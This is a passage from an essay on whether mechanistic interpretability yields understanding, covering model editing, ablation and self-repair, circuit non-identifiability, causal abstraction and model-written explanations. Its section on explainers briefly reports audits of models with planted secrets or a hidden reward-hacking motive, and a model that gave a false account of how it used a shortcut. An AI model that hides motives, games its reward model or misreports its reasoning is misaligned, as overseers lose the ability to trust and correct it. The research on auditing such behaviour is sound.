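A coherence theorist would have expected this, because the editors treated the fact as an entry in a list and ignored its place in a system. They knew how to change what the model says about one subject, but not how it gets from that claim to others. If someone replaces one line in the memorising student's notes, he will recite the new line along with all the old ones that conflict with it.

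However, the network may connect facts differently from an atlas, and its own connections are the ones that matter here. A chatbot might work out the country from the city every time, or it might have learned the two separately. If it learned them separately, someone who understood it well would predict that editing the city would leave the answer about the country unchanged. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the side effects of edits mainly to correlations among the model's internal representations, which don't always match the connections people would make. So a failed ripple test doesn't by itself show that the editors misunderstood the network. It does count against them that they couldn't tell from their account of where the fact was which neighbouring answers would change.

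The method that did best on these tests required no knowledge of the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues stated the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". With one model, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. The model could then use whatever mechanisms it has for drawing consequences from the new fact, though the effect lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt.

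### When other parts compensate

The engineers could also try ablation, which means removing a part to find out what it does. If the chatbot then behaves as before, the part may still have mattered, because other parts of a language model often change their activity to make up for a missing one.

Researchers first noticed this self-repair in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads copy a name into the model's answer. When they ablated all three, later heads partly compensated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the compensation to two heads. These normally work against copying, so they had less to suppress once the copying stopped.

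McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a model with seven billion parameters. They measured a layer's direct effect, which is how far its own output pushes the model towards its answer with the other layers held fixed. They also measured its total effect, which is how much the answer changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt the layers that follow. In one case, after they ablated the attention step in layer 18, the attention step in layer 20 pushed harder for the same answer. Some late feed-forward steps, which usually suppress the leading answer, also suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the lost direct effect.

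Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right next word, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

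Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from another head or feed-forward step taking over. Before producing an answer, the network rescales its running total to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network scales up what is left. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head increases the scaling by 2 per cent. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

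A weak response to ablation could therefore mean that the part does nothing, or that it does a lot that the rest of the network can replace. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important parts are more likely to have this protection. If so, ranking parts by the damage their removal causes would put some important ones near the bottom. This problem is worse than the one Ben had with his box of switches, because his second route to the lamp stayed the same whatever he did to the first, whereas removing part of a network also changes what other parts compute. Researchers can prevent those changes by freezing the later parts at their original activations, but then they miss any effect the ablated part normally has through those parts.

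Self-repair also limits control. Engineers who ablate the head that most strongly promotes French text may find that other heads promote it instead.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Ablation can mislead even when nothing compensates for the removed part. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that all the ones with no picture have a broken video card. Her finding is correct, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

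Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a more careful version of this experiment. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. The simulation was accurate down to each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, and the "behaviours" they studied were three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Unlike the brain, the chip is already understood, so they could check whether the methods revealed how it works.

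"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports a lesion study that disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when disabled, so a neuroscientist might mistakenly conclude that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

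No transistor is dedicated to a single game. The transistors make up simple general-purpose circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and a game fails to start if it needs a circuit that no longer works. The finding from the three games tested would probably not carry over to a fourth. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* because of the program on the cartridge, and removing parts of the chip could never have revealed that program.

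The other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although none of them had a direct role in setting it. A proper explanation of the chip would describe how it repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out on numbers held in a few small stores. It would also describe how the adder is built from logic gates, and each gate from transistors. The lesion study produced none of this explanation, which engineering students learn.

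Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of the chip, so they could already predict everything it would do, and they could stop a game whenever they liked. An ability theorist who required only prediction and control would have to say that they understood the chip before they began. Someone with only the simulation would be in Cleo's position with the box of switches, except that they would get each answer by running the simulation rather than from memory.

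Interpretability researchers have better options than this study might suggest. Jonas and Kording used only three complicated tasks, and they acknowledge that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can often set up something close to that in a network, as Nanda and colleagues did with addition, and they can patch in activations from a chosen input as well as remove parts. Still, the study is a reason not to name a part after whatever stops when someone removes it.

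### Were the explanations too thin?

One response to these results is that the researchers hadn't explained enough. A causal trace shows that restoring certain activations brings back an answer, but not what those activations represent, how the network computed them or what else uses them. It may not even identify the right weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a part can have important activations without its own weights being the source of the capability. A part that only passes on a fact computed earlier would be an example.

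If this response is right, better explanations should lead to better edits, and some evidence suggests they do. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues that tracing a fact's effect on the output is a poor guide to editing. They suspected that tracing favours the parts of the model that turn a fact into an answer over those that look the fact up. To find the lookup stage for facts about athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then edited only those layers to change which sport the model associated with some of the athletes. These edits were more likely than edits elsewhere to hold when the model was tested with multiple-choice questions, and were harder to undo by retraining the model on some of the original facts.

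Stronger evidence comes from models in which researchers know where the information is because they put it there. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models on profiles of fictional people from an existing dataset, including their email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. Training on each group of people could change only that group's 5 per cent of the weights, chosen at random from most of the model. The researchers then tested methods for making the model "unlearn" some of the people, and scored each method on how well its changes picked out the weights that held the data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

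The best existing method scored 0.515 when it removed email addresses from the smaller model, even though it had worked well judging by the model's answers. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning, reports that some experiments found that changing random regions of a model worked as well as changing carefully chosen ones. The low score may explain this finding, if it means that the careful choices are barely better than chance.

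Boglioni and colleagues also gave a simple method the true location, which raised its score to 0.915. Judged by the model's answers, the method given the true location was only slightly better than its best rival. But after they trained the models a little more, on other people's details, it leaked the fewest deleted email addresses. Two methods that first estimate a location, one of them a descendant of ROME, leaked a large share. For phone numbers and driving licences, the best existing method resisted the attack equally well. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary training may spread a fact so widely that it has no compact location.

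These findings limit what we can conclude from Hase and colleagues, who judged every edit, including their erasures, by the model's answers. Interventions at many points between the stored fact and the output can change an answer, but someone who wants to remove a customer's address permanently has a much stronger reason to find out where it is stored.

### Or are explanation and control different goods?

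Another response is that we should not have expected an explanation of a behaviour to tell us how to change it. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, lists understanding, explanation, prediction and control as separate possible goals of science. Astronomers, for example, can explain eclipses but can't prevent them. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) makes the converse point about neural networks, that a direction can steer a model well without representing the concept it seems to control.

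Recent work on editing has moved somewhat towards this view. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about where a model stores something as only one input to deciding which weights to change. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) looked for an easy measurement that would let developers predict whether editing a located part of a model would work better than training the model to imitate corrections. None of the measurements it tested worked for every model. Barez and colleagues still think that studying mechanisms can make control more reliable, but say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

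The comparison with eclipses is limited because researchers can change any number in a network, whereas nobody can move the moon. If they understood a network in the way Woodward or Dellsén describes, they would know what each change would do, including which changes would have no effect, be undone or damage something else. Causal tracing doesn't provide that knowledge, so its failure to guide edits is weak evidence that explanation and control are separate. The success of "Imagine that" is better evidence, but only for the claim that control doesn't always need an explanation.

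A good explanation doesn't guarantee that a convenient change exists. If the same part serves many behaviours, as the chip's adding circuits do, nobody can remove it to get rid of just one of them, however well they understand it. But someone who understood the chip would know to change the cartridge instead of looking for a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

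## If several explanations fit a network equally well, is it understood?

Suppose two of the clothing chain's engineers each find a circuit for the French replies. The circuits share no parts, and both pass every test the engineers know how to run. A statistician would say these tests leave the explanation unidentified. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence could, in principle, single it out. Researchers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if identifiability were guaranteed.

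### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, so that they could count how many explanations pass the usual tests. The task was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

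A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and answer 1 if it finds either. Both methods give the same answers, so researchers have to look at the neurons to find out which steps the network takes.

Méloux and colleagues listed the network's possible circuits, deleted everything outside each one, and kept the 85 that still got every answer right. They then looked for sets of logical steps that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

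One neuron can match several steps, depending on the threshold at which a researcher counts it as "on". Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. A researcher who sets the threshold at 0.3 will conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, while one who sets it at 0.9 will conclude that it detects whether both are.

They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. To pass the test, replacing those neurons' activations had to change the network's answer exactly as changing the corresponding step would change the algorithm's. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 ways.

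When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and preferring sparser circuits did not narrow them to one.

These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement. For another of the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues list two algorithms that use the same neurons for the same steps and differ only in whether an activation means "both" or "not both". The two readings of my imaginary neuron could also be parts of one better reading, that the neuron counts the 1s. And XOR has only four possible inputs, so the network's answers can't rule out many explanations. But different labels can't account for circuits made of different neurons.

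The problem extends beyond toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper, proves that one task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap.

The argument in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* depends on a language model's parts adding their outputs together. Different selections of parts can produce nearly the same total, just as 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 both make 7, and a large model has an enormous number of possible selections.

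Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative explanations of the same behavior in three small language models. To answer "Scar" to one question about *The Lion King*, a model first had to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The models then preferred "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and did the same for other two-step questions. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

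### Matching an algorithm to a network

The second search for XOR explanations used a simple form of causal abstraction, a precise account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates causal abstraction with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does.

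An obvious algorithm has three steps: check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and compare the results. Suppose a network is given two squares, then a star and a moon, and answers "no". Researchers replace the activations they think represent the result of the second step with those from a puzzle whose second pair is two moons. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now answer "yes", because the third step receives "match" for both pairs.

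In general, an algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if

τ(L after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i),

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. Researchers usually test this with many swaps like the one above, and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

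The result depends heavily on which translations are allowed. In earlier work on this puzzle, researchers could not match the algorithm's steps to separate groups of neurons. They found a match after rotating the activations, which means measuring them along new directions that each combine several neurons.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, provided it is reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task then perfectly matches any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

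- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network gets the task right.

Roughly, the activations at any layer are enough to identify the input, so a complex enough translation can calculate from them what the algorithm would do at each step. It can then convert any change to the algorithm into activations that produce the required answer. Such a translation works like an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

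Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should supply "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. It matched language models with random weights 100 per cent of the time when the translation was flexible. With rotations and similar linear translations, the match was nearly perfect only once the model had finished training.

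The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but they deny that this always explains much. A good explanation should help predict what happens in new cases. If a child solves the puzzle with the three-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to solve it with arrows. A lookup table for shapes and faces supports no such prediction. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible translation on names that were not in its training data, it mostly failed.

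This is awkward for the simplest ability theory. Geiger and colleagues point out that an unrestricted translation guarantees perfect control of the network, but only for the algorithm's own what-if questions. Yet an engineer who used one to control a random network would have learned hardly anything about it, because the translation would be doing the task. An ability theorist can avoid this result by counting only abilities that extend to new inputs.

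Allowing only linear translations removes most, but not all, of the freedom. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear translations imitate the step researchers were looking for by linking unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the results in a standard way. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked active by chance.

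*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have applied probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction to networks with random weights and found plausible results. Correcting for the number of tests fixes only the easiest cases.

The paper's main remedy is to compare a finding with the results of applying the same method to suitable alternatives. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But the researchers also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and they could not statistically distinguish the trained model's score from the copies' scores at any layer.

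If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 100 copies, it is 31/101, or about 0.31, if 30 of them do as well, and 1/101, or about 0.01, if none does. A probe can find real information even when the p-value is high, because words such as "dreadful" reveal a lot about a review and random layers preserve some of this information. The probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that training taught the network to extract it.

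Random weights aren't always the right comparison. Yavuz also found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals also made almost no difference. The model needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that the signal was related to the particular city.

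*Dead Salmons* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. The best explanation e has the lowest average error,

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer, e's answer),

where D measures the gap between the two answers to each question. Researchers would also report how uncertain the estimate is. If several explanations tie, they should report all of them instead of picking one.

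Asking more questions about a network can distinguish between explanations that fit it equally well. Suppose parts A and B of the network both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Three circuits give the right output for both values of X.

| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
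| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the last two columns, there is no reason to prefer A over B, since they are exact copies. Choosing the smallest circuit would even rule out the correct one. The two interventions show which circuit is correct, but they were easy to choose because the example is small. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

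### Many coherent stories

Coherence theories of truth and justification have long faced a similar objection, that many incompatible systems of belief can each be coherent. Moritz Schlick complained in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934) that if coherence were the test of truth, a well-made fairy tale would be as true as a history book. A common reply is to give priority to observations, as Thagard and Verbeurgt do. That rules out the fairy tale, but it doesn't help the engineers with two circuits, because they accept the same observations.

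Researchers could ask which circuit fits better with what else they know. The most promising evidence is how each fit changes during training. In the mango experiment, the linear translation matched better as the model learned the task, while the most flexible translation matched almost perfectly from the start. An account that fits equally well before and after training leaves out whatever the model learned. Sutter and colleagues find this argument for linear translations appealing but say they can't justify it formally.

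Other behaviours are a less reliable guide. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations per network when they trained it on more logical tasks (up to four). This is weak evidence for coherence, because a network that does more tasks probably just has fewer unused components from which to make alternative circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from large components overlap a great deal even when the tasks are unrelated. The overlap is also weak evidence for a unified account of the tasks, since it arises mostly because the circuits include the same large blocks. Circuits built from single neurons differ between tasks, but they also vary within one task.

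Comparison with other models is even weaker evidence for an explanation, since similar networks can do modular addition by either the Clock or the Pizza method. It is also hard to tell when two networks share an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers can add an idle variable to a circuit, or redescribe its variables, without making the circuit less faithful.

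Coherence can help engineers choose between circuits when it leads them to a test that one circuit might fail, such as checking whether a France feature also affects prices. If they only ask which circuit gives the more coherent account, the old objection applies again, because either engineer can add beliefs that fit her own circuit.

### When several explanations can all be right

Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues question whether one explanation must be chosen over the others. Their view works well for descriptions at different levels, such as one feature for France and twenty for French towns. It is harder to apply to the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the type of explanation in advance.

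Pluralism can also work at a single level if the circuits are interchangeable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task. In this task, a model that has read "A B C D" sees "A B C" again later and should continue with "D". The results suggested that the models use one mechanism for rare and common words, although the circuits found with each looked different. Connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core that most of the groups shared achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common words supported the same conclusion.

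To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms. The differences between circuits in the copying task therefore seem to come mainly from the search method, which has to choose among interchangeable connections. Several of the circuits can be acceptable descriptions, as long as nobody claims that one of them is the only route.

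*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that varying seven reasonable choices in how to find and test circuits produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Pluralism helps much less here, because if two circuits imply different answers to the same question about what the network would do, at least one of them is wrong about it.

Another response is to stop asking which explanation is true. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, on which scientists can accept a theory because it predicts what they observe, without believing its claims about things they can't observe. Someone could likewise use a sparse autoencoder's features to predict what a network will do, without believing that the network uses those features. But van Fraassen's view seems less natural for networks than for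 electrons, because researchers can read and change every activation. The paper recommends describing the whole set of explanations that fit and working out what evidence would narrow it down.

The set of explanations that fit can be worth knowing even if nobody narrows it further. An engineer who can't choose between two accounts of a chatbot's French replies still understands whatever the accounts agree on, and she knows which predictions to distrust. If both circuits turn out to be real and either can produce French, she understands the chatbot better than a colleague who found only one.

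## Who understands when another model writes the explanation?

Engineers who can't choose between two circuits, or don't have the months it takes to find one, could train a second model to explain the first. They would then read its answers in plain English instead of tracing circuits themselves. The answers are often wrong, and even a correct one may not help them understand the network any better.

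### Training a model to explain

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. They added recorded activations at marked places in each copy's input, followed by a question, such as whether the text that produced them was positive. They knew what that text was, so they could train the copy to answer correctly. The training set of about a million examples also included questions about a chatbot's standing instructions and requests to predict the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded.

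Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, used a training signal that needs no labelled answers. They cut web text into runs of three short passages. Llama-3.1-8B reads the first two, and an encoder reduces the model's activations at each word of the second to 16 concepts from a learned list of 32,768. A decoder receives the concepts but not the activations, and learns to predict the third passage. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor its choice of concepts to the answer, and a person can look up which concepts the decoder received.

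A companion essay, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, generalises this approach. Researchers would pick a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions, and train an assistant on it with as much data as possible. The hope is that "some agent (the AI assistant)" will understand the network completely.

A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Reconstruction is usually scored as 1 minus the ratio of the average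 error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If the average squared distance is 10 and the average error is 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers got readable text by first training both copies on summaries that Claude had written, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting from that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

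### What the explainers found

Researchers mostly test these tools on models with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. Their oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method, although it was not trained on activations from models with secrets. On three of four auditing tasks, it matched or beat every other method they compared, including those that only prompt the model.

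Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation. Their decoder mentioned the real shortcut much more often. But the shortcut was in the text Llama had read, so the decoder could have mentioned it without detecting that Llama used it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the same problem for oracles, which may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that.

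In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic tested its autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its replies. This led it to put chocolate in recipes, for example. Auditors with the tool found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, and auditors without the tool found it less than 3 per cent of the time. The auditors were language models, and another language model graded their reports, so this result doesn't show that any person understood the motive.

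A better example of human understanding comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. They guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with a reply still in the original language, then searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions gave them the idea, but they understood the fault because they connected it to how training works and checked their guess.

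### Picking out an activation without explaining it

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracle often gives wrong answers and doesn't indicate when an answer is uncertain. The autoencoders' descriptions include invented details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they described a text's general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring words. But the share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

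Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the errors by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The remedy also works only for claims that someone can check against the text. A claim that the model is planning a rhyme, or suspects a test, is much harder to check.

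Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. Suppose a description says that an activation is associated with words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry" to rebuild the activation. If the second claim were replaced with one that the model is guessing the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the new claim was true.

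Some evidence supports explanations written by another model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a system by Chalnev, similar to Anthropic's autoencoders, whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple probes were better at classifying the same activations, though. In an artificial setting with known facts, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalisers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of such codes in Anthropic's autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the reconstruction score. These tests are evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but they can't rule out false claims, because paraphrase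 and translation preserve them.

Interventions test an explanation better than reconstruction scores do. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse instead, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as they intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the activation affects the rhyme, but point out that the evidence comes from the steering rather than the reconstruction score.

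Two of Huang and colleagues' examples differ in how well the evidence supports their decoder's explanation. When Llama refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder attributed such refusals to fear of legal liability about half the time. A concept with a loosely legal label was active in 48 of 50 cases. This shows at most that Llama represented something related to law, which may not have influenced the refusal. Llama also tends to say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes mentioned dates when explaining this mistake. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects it, which is good reason to believe the explanation.

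### Why fluency is weak evidence

Language models nearly always write explanations that read well, which makes the explanations hard to doubt. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune software in two domains and explain their choices. The explanations were coherent in both. The models' changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right in the domain where they could observe few of the relevant causes, but 30 points less often in the domain where they could observe more.

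The combined difference of 61 points is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 91, and these models were explaining their own choices rather than another model's activations. But the result fits with Claude's false description of its own arithmetic, and the general point needs only a little probability. Fluency is evidence of truth to the extent that the ratio

P(fluent | true) / P(fluent | false)

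is greater than 1. If a model writes fluently 99 per cent of the time whether or not it is right, the ratio is 1 and its fluency is no evidence at all. Fluency is better evidence when it comes from a mechanic, because people who don't understand engines find it hard to talk about them convincingly for long.

### Being told why

If the explainer correctly tells the clothing chain's manager that "Lyon did it", he is no better off than when the engineers told him this.

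Philosophers disagree about whether people can pass on understanding by testimony, as they pass on knowledge. Linda Zagzebski thinks they can't, and that a good teacher can only set up conditions in which the student may come to understand. Alison Hills doubts that being told why something is so gives anyone the abilities she thinks understanding requires. Kenneth Boyd replies that some understanding is easy enough to get from testimony. The unplugged tumble-dryer seems to be such a case. If a neighbour had phoned Lauren to say that it was unplugged, she would have understood why it had stopped just as well as she did by looking.

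The neighbour's remark helps Lauren understand because she lacks only one fact, whereas the manager doesn't know how the facts are connected. An engineer who already knew that the country and the message's language compete to determine the reply could hear "Lyon did it" and understand immediately. So a correct answer from an explainer can add a lot to the understanding of someone who already has most of it.

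Someone who starts with less could keep asking questions, such as what would have happened with Milan instead of Lyon, or with a longer message, and gradually work out how the chatbot chooses a language. The explainer's answers would then serve her much as experiments do. But this requires reliable answers to what-if questions, which present tools seem weak at giving. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested predictions of whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a method given only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better explainer of single activations wouldn't help, and the engineer would have to run the experiments.

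### Too much detail for one person

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models that write Python, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for trying to understand networks fully, though he concedes that this may be impossible. A commenter replied that full understanding is impossible if it means one person could answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system. The commenter's reason was that models absorb much of the world's detail, and no human can hold it all.

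Perhaps nobody has to hold all the detail in mind, because a person might be able to look up what each question requires. The commenter anticipates this answer and objects that she would still have to know that nothing she hadn't looked up affected the result. An engineer who wants to know whether a chatbot will ever quote a wrong price can study the parts that handle prices. To be certain, she must also rule out interference from every other part, which requires all the detail she hoped to avoid. She could settle for a well-supported answer instead. The commenter says that such a modest goal is hardly "ambitious" any more, and doubts that even this is easy, since networks repair themselves and contain parts that work against one another.

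Another answer is to divide the work. Perhaps no single person understands every part of an airliner, but the engine specialists and the wing specialists do between them. This works because the designers limited how the parts interact and documented those interactions. Nobody did that for a language model, so if one team studies reply languages and another studies prices, both may miss that the two depend on the same France feature. Someone has to understand how the teams' findings fit together, and there may be too many findings for that person too. A coherence theorist would also ask whether a group understands anything if none of its members grasps the connections.

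Idealisation seems to be the best answer. Physicists understand the air in a room without knowing where any particular molecule is. Much of the detail in a language model consists of facts about the world, and someone could understand how the model stores and retrieves facts without learning them all. Molecules are alike enough that their differences average out, but one unusual circuit could determine what a model does in some rare situation, and an idealised account might omit it. The commenter is therefore probably right that no person will be able to answer every question about a large model with certainty. But nobody can answer every question about kidneys or economies with certainty either, and some people understand those quite well.

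### Understanding that people can teach

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) propose a reason why people value accounts that leave out most of the detail. They define understanding a domain as having a mental model that represents how its parts depend on one another and helps to predict and compress data about it. They treat compression as a by-product of prediction, since people don't need to store what they can predict, whereas Wilkenfeld identifies understanding with compression.

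They measure compression in bits. Let L(D) be the length of some data written out in full, L(M) the length of a model, and L(D|M) the length of whatever the model leaves unpredicted. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

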